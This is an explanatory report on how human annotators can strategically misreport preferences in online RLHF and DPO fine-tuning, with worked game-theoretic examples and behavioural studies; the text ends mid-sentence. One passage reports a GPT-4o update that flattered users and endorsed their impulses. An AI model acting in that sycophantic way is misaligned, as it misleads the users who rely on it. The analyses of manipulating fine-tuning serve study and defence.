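# Strategic human feedback in online fine-tuning of language models

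## How a model is fine-tuned on human feedback in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using human judgements of its responses. A developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and on example answers. The developer shows people pairs of the model's responses, asks which is better, and changes the model so that responses of the preferred kind become more likely. An annotator here is anyone whose judgement is used in this training, whether a paid worker or a user who presses a thumbs-up button. Many developers use online fine-tuning, in which they repeat this cycle and each time collect judgements on responses from the newly updated model. Annotators then have a reason to consider more than which response is better, because their judgement today helps to shape the model they will judge or use later.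 Strategic feedback is feedback that an annotator distorts in order to influence that later model.

Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### One training round

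Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, modelled the loop as a game between a provider and its annotators, and their round is a convenient one to follow. The provider draws a batch of prompts, and the model from the previous round writes two responses to each. Every annotator sees every pair and forms a belief, which is the probability that the first response will turn out better than the second. Each then submits a report, also a number between 0 and 1, which may differ from the belief. The provider combines the reports for a pair into one aggregate:

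$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is annotator $i$'s report and $w_i$ is that annotator's weight. Suppose three annotators report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 (an example made up for this report). With equal weights, the aggregate is 0.6. If the first annotator's weight doubles, the aggregate rises to 0.675.

The provider trains the model on the aggregates and releases it. It then learns from customers' experience which response in each pair they actually preferred, and records this as a 1 or a 0. Finally, it uses those outcomes to change the weights, and the updated model writes the next round's pairs.

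Hao and Duan describe current practice as the same loop without the last step, with every weight fixed at one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), describes a messier process. Each crowdworker chatted with the model, chose between two candidate replies at each turn and carried on from there, so there was no panel scoring a shared set of pairs. The researchers gave every comparison equal weight, which gives more influence to annotators who label more. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, or some 4% each on average (arithmetic derived here).

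### From comparisons to a new model

To train on comparisons, a developer needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $s(x,y)$, and makes the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ depend on the gap between the two scores:

$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{e^{s(x,y)} + e^{s(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(s(x,y) - s(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

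Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula uses one score per response, regardless of who is judging, so two annotators who want different things look like one noisy annotator to a developer fitting it.

The older route from here to a new model runs through a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns an estimate of the score. The developer fits it by making the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, this means minimising

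$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

The developer then has the language model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

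Bai and colleagues trained their language model on 137,000 prompts from their collected conversations and another 369,000 that a language model had written. No annotator had compared responses to the extra prompts. The reward model scored those responses by generalizing from annotators' earlier choices, so a bias in the labels could affect conversations that no annotator saw.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the separate reward model. They started from the same goal, a high score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For any scoring function, the best model under that goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the score in terms of the model:

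$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimise directly on the comparisons:

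$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Hao and Duan use DPO for the training step of their round.

### Binary labels and probability reports

Both losses take a winner and a loser as input, which is mostly what developers collect, though interfaces often record more detail. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers express a strength of preference, but discarded the comparisons with the weakest setting and treated the rest as binary choices. According to Lambert, other projects also reduce their scales to binary choices before they train a reward model. Meta's researchers kept some of the extra information in *Llama 2* (2023), their account of an openly released family of chat models. Annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly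 better, or negligibly better or unsure, a scale still much coarser than a probability. The researchers subtracted a margin inside the reward-model loss, larger for stronger ratings, which pushed the two responses' scores further apart.

Theorists usually connect a preference probability to a binary label by treating the label as a random draw. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), each query returns a 1 with the true preference probability and a 0 otherwise. If people label this way, the average of many labels approaches that probability. But someone who thinks there is a 0.7 probability that one response is better may pick that response every time. Ten annotators who do this for the same response produce ten identical labels, with an average of 1.0 (derived here). Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on their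 helpfulness data predicted the frequency of human choices very well. This is some evidence that pooled labels carry graded information, but it leaves open how one person's label relates to their belief.

Hao and Duan assume that annotators submit the probability itself. Their printed DPO loss has no slot for a fractional value, but there is a natural way to read it. Let the first response count as the winner with probability $P$, the aggregate, and as the loser with probability $1-P$. The expected loss on a pair is then lowest when

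$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} = \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This step and the numbers that follow are derived here. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target model for an aggregate of 0.70 favours $y$ over $y'$ about 5.4 times as strongly as the reference did. At 0.75 the factor is 9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift raises the factor from about 4,800 to about 59,000. A modest change in the aggregate can therefore change the target model a lot, though real training stops well short of such targets because it takes limited steps and must fit many pairs at once.

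The two formats also give an annotator different ways to misreport. An annotator who submits probabilities can change a 0.7 to a 0.9, but one who submits a binary label can only misreport by naming the response they think is worse. Most of the theory concerns probabilities while most of the data consists of binary labels, and a proof about probabilities does not automatically cover binary labels.

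### Fixed datasets and repeated collection

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for a static dataset of comparisons, collected once before training. An annotator in that setting can influence one model and then has no further part in the process. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes offline, periodic and online versions of training. In the offline version, the developer trains only after the starting model has generated all the responses. In the periodic version, the developer stops after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, trains a new model on all the data so far, and uses that model to generate the next responses. In the online version, the developer updates both the reward model and the language model slightly after every batch.

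Developers collect new feedback each round because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and the language model's responses become less like the old ones as it improves. In *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers warn that this can quickly degrade the reward model's accuracy, so they gathered new comparisons on the latest model before each new round of tuning. Bai and colleagues tested the benefit by training two models with the same settings on equally large sets of about 44,000 comparisons. The first set contained only responses from their earliest model. The second drew a third of its comparisons from models already updated in the loop and another third from an intermediate stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the second set, and because the sets were the same size, the gain did not come from having more data.

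Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report a larger effect. Their best online method, which also favours pairs about which the reward model is uncertain, matched offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. If such gains carry over to real annotators, each label, honest or dishonest, makes up about ten times as large a share of the total (derived here). The experiment could not test the effect of dishonesty, because the "annotator" was a large reward model. The researchers turned its scores into Bradley-Terry probabilities and sampled its choices from them.

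How long a report is used for training also varies. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers ran six rounds and collected new annotations in each. They trained each round's reward model on all the preference data available by then, but used only the latest batches for DPO. A label given in the first round therefore helped train all six reward models. In Hao and Duan's game, each round's training set contains only that round's aggregates, and an annotator's weight is all that carries over to the next round.

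### How often deployed systems update

The first large projects already collected comparisons weekly. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons of the updated models' responses. Annotators for *Llama 2* delivered more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, from which Meta trained five successive versions, so the model changed less often than the data arrived. Lambert writes that a typical contract with a data vendor provides weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with the hope of visible improvement by the fourth or fifth.

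More recent work also uses feedback from the users of released products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 versions of Meta's social chat models between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks (derived here). Eight of them were released to users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The researchers considered user behaviour too noisy to be the main reward. In the end, they used only whether a user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples.

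OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports a slower pace of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For the update of April 25, 2025, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The new model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Users didn't need to rate strategically to cause this problem. Meta's researchers describe a milder form of it in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model on a million conversations, a tenth of which had a user's "love" reaction. Its high scores often went to warm farewells, and it was poor at separating factual answers from non-factual ones.

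The fastest loops in these accounts are at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The model is trained on whether users accept its suggestions, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a full cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, including a check for regressions before release. Cursor says that most other providers instead train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months.

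In practice, models are updated repeatedly, at intervals from hours to months. The systems with the shortest intervals also differ most from the theory. For example, a programmer who rejects a suggestion does so in the course of their work, without reporting a probability or comparing two responses.

### Expert advice, regret and the squared-error score

In the last step of Hao and Duan's round, the provider changes the annotators' weights after an outcome. This step comes from an older problem called prediction with expert advice. In each round of that problem, a forecaster must state the probability of some event, such as rain tomorrow. Several advisers first offer their own probabilities, and nobody knows in advance which adviser is best. The forecaster combines these probabilities, sees whether the event happens, and then gives less weight to the advisers who were further off. In fine-tuning,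 the annotators are the advisers, the provider is the forecaster, and the event is that customers prefer the first response.

Hao and Duan measure the forecaster's loss as squared error, $(r-Y)^2$, where $r$ is the stated probability and the outcome $Y$ is 1 or 0. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best single adviser, chosen in hindsight. In fine-tuning, annotators may misreport their beliefs, so the best annotator's loss is calculated from their true beliefs.

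A small example, derived here, shows how regret behaves. Adviser A says 0.8 in every round and adviser B says 0.4, and over four rounds the outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 1. A's total loss is 0.76 and B's is 1.24. A forecaster who always takes the plain average says 0.6 and loses 0.84, for a regret of 0.08, or 0.02 per round. If the pattern repeats, the regret per round stays at 0.02 because B keeps half the weight. Theorists look for rules under which total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the regret per round.

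Squared error has a second use, because it can also reward honesty. A scoring rule is proper if an adviser gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Take an adviser with belief $p$ who reports $r$. By their own lights the outcome is 1 with probability $p$, so the loss they expect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-Y)^2\big] = p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = r^2 - 2pr + p$$

$$= (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

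The second term does not contain $r$, and the first is zero only at $r = p$. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.25, and a report of 1 has 0.30.

Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggeration. Under absolute error, $|r-Y|$, the same adviser expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1 (derived here). If the form accepts only 0 or 1, the adviser does best under squared error by naming the more likely response. That report is honest, but it doesn't show whether the belief was 0.51 or 0.99.

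The proof assumes that the adviser's only goal is a low expected loss on this one forecast, that someone eventually observes the outcome, and that the report cannot change that outcome. Weather forecasting meets the last condition because forecasts don't affect the weather. An annotator's report, however, changes the model that customers later use, so the provider has to make sure that the outcome it records still shows which of the two responses is better, which is what the annotator was asked to judge.

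## What an annotator can gain by misreporting

An annotator who expects a report to affect later rounds may want the next model to suit their own taste, or may want more weight or more pay. Depending on the motive, the same belief can lead to opposite reports. Suppose Ines believes with probability 0.6 that the first of two responses will turn out better. If she wants to pull an average towards her own view, her best report may be 0. If she wants more weight, her best report under one simple rule for awarding it is 0.8 or more. If she earns a bonus for agreeing with colleagues, her best report is whatever she expects them to report. A provider therefore needs some idea of what its annotators want before it can choose a remedy.

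### Moving the average

The annotators in Hao and Duan's 2024 game want to pull the aggregate towards their own preferences. Hao and Duan compare them to a user who can rate responses from 0 to 10 but gives only 0s and 10s, because extreme ratings move the overall score furthest towards the score the user thinks is right.

The same thing happens with probabilities (this example is derived here). Ines wants the aggregate at 0.6, Jack wants it at 0.7 and Karim at 0.9, and the provider takes a plain average. If all three report these numbers, the aggregate is 0.733, which is too high for Ines. She can bring it down to 0.6 by reporting 0.2. That is too low for Jack, who raises his report to 1 and lifts the aggregate to 0.7. Karim also goes to 1, which brings the aggregate back to 0.733, and Ines responds by dropping to 0. The reports are now 0, 1 and 1, and the aggregate is 0.667. Ines would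 still like it lower and the other two would like it higher, but all three have reached an end of the scale. This is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own report.

Ines mildly prefers the first response, but in equilibrium she reports complete preference for the second. This brings the aggregate closer to her target, from 0.133 away under honest reports to 0.067. The aggregate is as far from Jack's target as before, but on the other side. Karim is worse off than if everyone had been honest, and he exaggerates only because honesty would now leave him even worse off. By the DPO formula with $\beta = 0.5$, the target model favours the first response about 7.6 times as strongly as the reference model does when reports are honest, but only 4 times as strongly in equilibrium.

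A short formula, also derived here, shows how much an annotator has to exaggerate. Let $s$ be their share, $t$ their target and $R$ the weighted average of everyone else's reports. The report that puts the aggregate exactly on target is

$$r = t + \frac{1-s}{s}\,(t - R)$$

The multiplier on the gap is 2 with three equal annotators and 19 with twenty. If nineteen annotators report an average of 0.60 and the twentieth wants 0.65, the formula gives 1.6, so the twentieth's best available report is the maximum, 1. This raises the aggregate to 0.62, compared with 0.6025 under an honest report. In a large panel, each annotator has little influence on the aggregate, but a small disagreement is enough to make an extreme report their best choice.

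Binary labels don't remove the problem. If they report honestly, Ines, Jack and Karim all choose the first response, and the aggregate is 1.0, which is higher than any of them wants. Ines or Jack can gain by switching, and if only one of them does, the aggregate is again 0.667. If both switch, it falls to 0.333, and each would have done better by reporting honestly while the other switched.

All of this depends on the annotators wanting an intermediate value. That makes sense for someone who wants the training data to match their belief, or who wants the model to vary its answers. Someone who wants the first response as often as possible has a target of 1, and on a binary form they do best by labeling honestly.

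Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model taste more directly. Their annotators care about what the trained model does, not about the aggregate. In one example, two annotators judge responses that differ in two qualities, say brevity and warmth. Response $a$ has half a unit of each, and response $b$ has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. One annotator values only brevity and the other only warmth. The provider estimates each person's preferences from their labels, adds them up and picks the response with the higher total, which is $a$, by 1 to 0.75. The annotator who values brevity gets 0.5 from it.

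She can do better by labelling as if she disliked warmth exactly as much as her colleague likes it. Warmth then cancels out of the total, the provider picks $b$, and her value rises to 0.75. Social welfare, the pair's average value, falls from 0.5 to 0.375 (derived here). She does not have to lie about brevity, the only thing she cares about. The example assumes the provider has enough labels to estimate both people's apparent preferences perfectly, so collecting more data would not prevent the manipulation.

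### Gaining weight

With fixed weights, Ines faces no penalty for reporting 0. If the provider scores her reports by squared error and her target is also her belief, her expected loss is 0.60 for reporting 0 and 0.24 for reporting honestly. Reporting 0 to move today's aggregate would then reduce her weight in later rounds.

Under a badly designed rule, wanting more weight can also be a reason to lie. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) illustrates this with a threshold rule. An annotator gets a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is further away but within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the weight Ines can expect from different reports, given her belief of 0.6. The rows for reports of 0.5 and of 0.2 or less are derived here rather than taken from the paper.

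| Report | Weight if the first response proves better | Weight if the second does | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Of the four reports, the honest one is the worst for Ines. A report of 0.6 is too cautious to earn full weight when she is right, and it earns nothing when she is wrong. She would do better even by backing the response she thinks is worse. Any annotator whose belief is between 0.5 and 0.8 has the same reason to report at least 0.8, so the provider cannot distinguish a slight preference from a fairly confident one. Honest reporting is optimal for beliefs of 0.8 and above and, by symmetry, for those of 0.2 and below.

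Hao and Duan also find that annotators can gain by exaggerating under a smoother, standard rule that shrinks weights exponentially with squared error. Smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee truthful reports, which depend on the rule's exact formula.

Both of their papers measure an annotator's success by adding up expected weight over all rounds. The 2024 paper justifies this by saying that weight is a means of influence. But the sum ignores how the annotator uses the weight. Someone who collects weight to change the model has to use it at some point, and the best time to misreport may be after many honest reports.

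The direction of the distortion changes if the provider never observes an outcome. The provider may then use expectation-maximisation (EM), which estimates the better response from the reports, gives more weight to annotators whose reports were close to the estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimates and weights stop changing. Hao and Duan point out that annotators can make themselves look reliable under this method by siding with the majority. If Ines expects most of her colleagues to favour the second response, favouring it too will give her reports more weight, although she believes the first is better.

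### Earning more

Hao and Duan use the same number to represent either an annotator's weight or their payment. If the provider set pay by the threshold rule, Ines would exaggerate in the same way. Other pay schemes create different incentives. For example, a flat fee per label gives an annotator a reason to work fast but no reason to favor one response over the other.

A bonus for agreement is riskier. Suppose a provider pays one dollar whenever two annotators choose the same response. Ines prefers the first response but thinks there is a 0.7 probability that her colleague will choose the second. Choosing the first would earn her 30 cents on average, and choosing the second would earn her 70 (derived here). These amounts don't depend on her own preference or the quality of the responses. If her colleague reasons the same way, both may choose a response that neither thinks is better.

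Pay can also lead people to lie about themselves. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, falsely claim to have the experience or device that a better-paid task requires. Their labels may be sincere, but they come from people the provider did not mean to ask.

### Steering the next comparison

In online fine-tuning, the labels people give now help determine which responses they will compare later. An annotator can therefore give a false label now to get a better choice later. Parliaments have a similar problem. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes the amendment procedure, which legislatures including the US Congress and the UK Parliament use. Members choose between two versions of a proposal by majority vote, then between the winner and the next version on the agenda, and so on until they have considered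 every version. Political scientists call it sophisticated voting when a member votes against their own preference in one of these steps to get a better final result.

The example that follows is derived here from standard results on such procedures. Three annotators rank three writing styles, from best to worst:

- Ines: A, B, C
- Jack: B, C, A
- Karim: C, A, B

The provider first compares A with B and trains the model to use whichever style the majority prefers. It then compares the updated model's style with C. If everyone is honest, A beats B with the votes of Ines and Karim, and then C beats A with the votes of Jack and Karim. The model ends up with C, which Ines likes least. Suppose she instead labels B as better than A in the first comparison. B wins by two votes to one, then beats C because Ines and Jack both prefer it. Ines gets her second choice instead of her last. Karim drops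 from his favourite style to his least favourite, and he can't prevent it, since he already voted for A.

Only a forward-looking annotator would misreport in this way. Ines likes B less than A, so her false label makes the next model worse for her, and she benefits only one round later. Annotators in Hao and Duan's game lack this motive because they value only weight.

The rankings in this example form a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With honest labels, the style that the provider leaves for the last comparison wins, so the provider decides the result by choosing the order, perhaps without noticing. An option that beats every other one in a direct majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. Lehtinen cites earlier proofs that when there is one, the order makes no difference if everyone votes sincerely, or if everyone votes strategically and knows the others'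 preferences. If three annotators rank three styles at random, the chance of a cycle is only one in 18 (derived here).

However, a single strategic annotator among honest ones can succeed even without a cycle. Suppose Ines now ranks the styles B-A-C, Jack A-B-C and Karim C-A-B, and the provider compares A with C before comparing the winner with B. Style A beats both of the others, so honest labels lead to A. If Ines labels C better than A, C wins the first comparison and then loses to B, her favourite. Karim could stop her by labelling A better than C, against his own preference, and he would gain from doing so because he prefers A to B. Without a cycle, then, misreporting works only if the other annotators don't anticipate it (derived here).

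Real preferences may not often offer such an opening. Bredereck and colleagues tested manipulation on real-world voting data and found that success took, on average, a coalition of more than half the voters. They counted voters whom a manipulator would have to add, which isn't quite the same as changing one's own labels. They also cite a study that found successful insincere votes to be very rare in the Norwegian parliament, which uses a related procedure. Ines makes up only a third of her panel, but she succeeds because her colleagues in the example are closely balanced.

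The example also assumes that the model switches completely to the winning style. Real training shifts probabilities gradually, so the losing style can still appear in later pairs, where annotators may choose it. If the provider retrains on old labels, as Meta did for its Llama 3 reward models, Ines's false label continues to count against A, the style she likes best.

### Why pooled labels act like a Borda count

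An annotator can gain from a false label even if the provider collects all the comparisons at once, because of how the Bradley-Terry model combines labels from annotators who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is any information that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive. A common example is the annotator's identity. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, while the minority who need the grant lose a great deal.

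Let $p(a,b)$ be the proportion of labels that favour response $a$ over response $b$, with $p(a,a)$ set at one half. The Borda count of $a$ is its average over the whole set of responses $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random, a small penalty on large scores, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

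Without the penalty, the best-fitting scores must predict the right average win rate for every response, since otherwise the developer could improve the fit by changing that response's score. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the average win rates. The two orders still match when the penalty is added.

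The Borda count is a voting rule under which each voter gives candidates points according to their rank. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by falsely ranking a strong rival low. The same trick works on a reward model, as an example derived for this report shows. Jack and Karim rank four responses A-B-C-D, Ines ranks them B-A-C-D, and each of them labels every pair. With honest labels, A has the highest count. If Ines falsely labels C and D as better than A and leaves her other labels honest, B, her favorite, has the highest count instead.

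| Response | Borda count with honest labels | Borda count with two false labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.792 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.458 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.208 |

B now has the highest score, even though two of the three annotators prefer A to B. Neither false label involved B. A provider that checked only the comparison between the two leading responses would find three honest labels.

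The example also shows why people with strong minority preferences might be tempted to misreport. A low-income student can label the Pell Grant answer as better, but a binary label can't express how much it matters to them. Lying would gain the student nothing if there were only two answers, but with several, they can use false labels to lower the ranking of the answers that compete most closely with the one they need.

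Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from their theorem and the literature on voting, but don't measure whether annotators act on it. The theorem also fits an online loop less well than a fixed dataset, because poor responses such as C and D appear less often as the model improves. The pairs are then no longer a uniform sample, and Ines gets fewer chances to choose C or D over A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of systems that learn how to combine people's preferences, lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

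### Carelessness and sabotage

Careless annotators also produce wrong labels, but random mistakes affect the data differently from deliberate misreporting. Suppose 70% of attentive annotators prefer the first response, and a fifth of all labels are coin flips. The expected proportion of labels for the first response falls to 0.66 (derived here). This is still a majority, and more labels make it easier to detect. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly prove that if people's errors are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response, the fitted scores rank the responses by average value. But carelessness can also add a bias that more labels from the same person won't remove, as when a tired annotator always picks the longer answer.

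Strategic labels also lean in one direction, but deliberately. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a strategic annotator as one whose labels are consistent with a false set of preferences. Such labels need not contradict each other, so a provider that repeats questions to find careless annotators could miss a strategic one.

A saboteur wants to harm the model and may accept a personal loss to do it. Research on corrupted feedback usually assumes that an adversary has altered some fraction of the data, and studies how well a training method works despite that. A truthful rule instead removes the gain from lying. This gives a saboteur no reason to stop, although reducing the weight on their feedback may limit the damage.

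An annotator can do great damage for a very small gain of her own, so we can't infer from the size of the damage that she intended sabotage. In a worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct, all but one of the annotators want response $a$. The remaining one gets a tiny benefit from $b$ and none from $a$. She pretends to care intensely about a quality that $b$ has in abundance but nobody really values. Her feigned preference just outweighs everyone else's real preferences combined, so the provider chooses $b$ and nearly all the social welfare is lost.

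### What an annotator has to know

Exploiting the threshold rule takes the least information. Ines needs to know the rule and her own belief, and she can ignore her colleagues. If the provider told her only her weight after each round, she could probably discover by trial and error that bold reports do better.

To move an average toward her target, she must also know whether the aggregate would otherwise land above or below it. A wrong guess can leave the aggregate much further from her target than an honest report would. Suppose her target is 0.6 and she reports 0 because she expects high reports, but her colleagues report 0.3 and 0.4. The aggregate is 0.233, whereas an honest report would have made it 0.433 (derived here). She doesn't need the exact numbers, though. If she is confident about the direction and the gap is large, the extreme report is the right one.

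To exploit an agreement bonus or EM weights, an annotator has to predict what most of her colleagues will report. This is easy on obvious questions, but there she probably shares the majority view and has no reason to lie. She gains by misreporting on questions where she knows she is in the minority.

To exploit the Borda count, she must know which response is the main rival to her favourite, and that the responses she promotes are too weak to win. If her ranking is still B-A-C-D, but Jack ranks the responses A-C-B-D and Karim ranks them C-A-B-D, honest labels still put A first. The two false labels that helped her before now make C win, and she likes C less than A (derived here).

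Steering demands the most, because Ines has to know the others' rankings, which comparison comes next and how far a label will move the model, and the vote must be close enough for her label to decide it. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* describes a similar difficulty in committees, where sophisticated voters need to know the relative strength of the groups around them and a complicated agenda makes strategies harder to form. A fine-tuning loop with thousands of prompts and freshly sampled responses is more complicated than a committee's agenda, so steering one particular comparison looks difficult for an ordinary annotator. Steering a broad trait such as tone or political slant may be easier, because the same choice comes up repeatedly and annotators who talk to each other can work out where the majority stands.

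A provider can make some of these distortions riskier by hiding annotators' reports from one another and randomising the order of comparisons. Neither measure fixes a faulty rule for weights or pay, which an annotator can exploit without knowing anything about the other annotators.

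## Whether people change their feedback when they expect a model to learn from it

Ines gains by misreporting in the examples above, but a real annotator might not notice the opportunity or might not want to take it. Researchers have tested the simpler question of whether people act differently when they are told that a machine will learn from them. People did so in a bargaining game and when using a music player. It is harder to say why, or whether any of these changes in behavior count as misreporting.

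### Teaching an AI to bargain

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. Many people reject low offers, although someone who only wanted money would accept any offer above zero.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used this game to see what people would give up to influence an AI. In their first experiment, they analysed data from 213 online participants, who each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. They told the other 103 nothing about training.

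The participants who believed they were training an AI rejected more of the offers that the researchers classed as unfair ($1 to $3). The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations (calculated here from the reported t-test), a fairly small effect. The two groups accepted higher offers about equally often. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no measurable difference.

Participants could have rejected these offers out of self-interest. An AI that learns which offers people accept may make them better ones next time, and the researchers had promised to triple the bonus rate in the later session. To test this, they ran a second experiment with 335 participants, adding a third group who were told that the AI would face only other people. This group had nothing to gain from training the AI, but they rejected unfair offers just as often as those who expected to meet it themselves.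 Both groups rejected them more often than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations (calculated for this report).

This is good evidence against a purely selfish motive, although Treiman and colleagues point out that participants may have hoped others would return the favour. The stakes were also tiny. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, and about 0.6 cents on average (derived here). People may be less generous when their wages are at stake. The webcam picture is another complication, because people who feel watched may follow social norms more closely whether or not they care what the AI learns.

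In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) used three further experiments to separate fairness from self-interest in a different way. Some participants were told that they were training an AI to respond to offers, and that they or other people would later make offers to it. A selfish participant would accept every offer, collecting the money now and training the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. However, a deliberate wish to teach the AI fairness would produce the same choices, so the result is stronger evidence against selfish planning than for intuition.

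Habit also plays a part. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the change in behaviour persisted even after the researchers told participants that their decisions no longer trained anything. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and Kool cautioned that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

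Like these participants, annotators for a language model are often online workers doing short tasks for small sums, and they may know that a model will learn from their choices. But the participants changed their actions and weren't asked to report a belief, so rejecting $2 wasn't a false statement. The equivalent in labelling would be an annotator who prefers a blunt answer for herself but labels the tactful one as better because she thinks a model should be tactful. Whether that is a misreport depends on what the provider asked her to judge.

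Many of the participants seem to have wanted the AI to behave well, including towards strangers. A provider can't remove this motive by making sure that annotators never use the model they train. The theory in the previous section has no annotator with quite this motive, since Ines wants influence, weight or money.

### Users who shape their own recommendations

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for people who act with later rounds in mind. Their model is also a useful definition of forward-looking behaviour. A user sees an item $Z_t$, responds with a behaviour $B_t$, such as liking or skipping it, and gets an immediate payoff $U(Z_t,B_t)$. A naive user picks the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user picks a way of behaving, $\pi$, that maximises the expected total over $T$ items:

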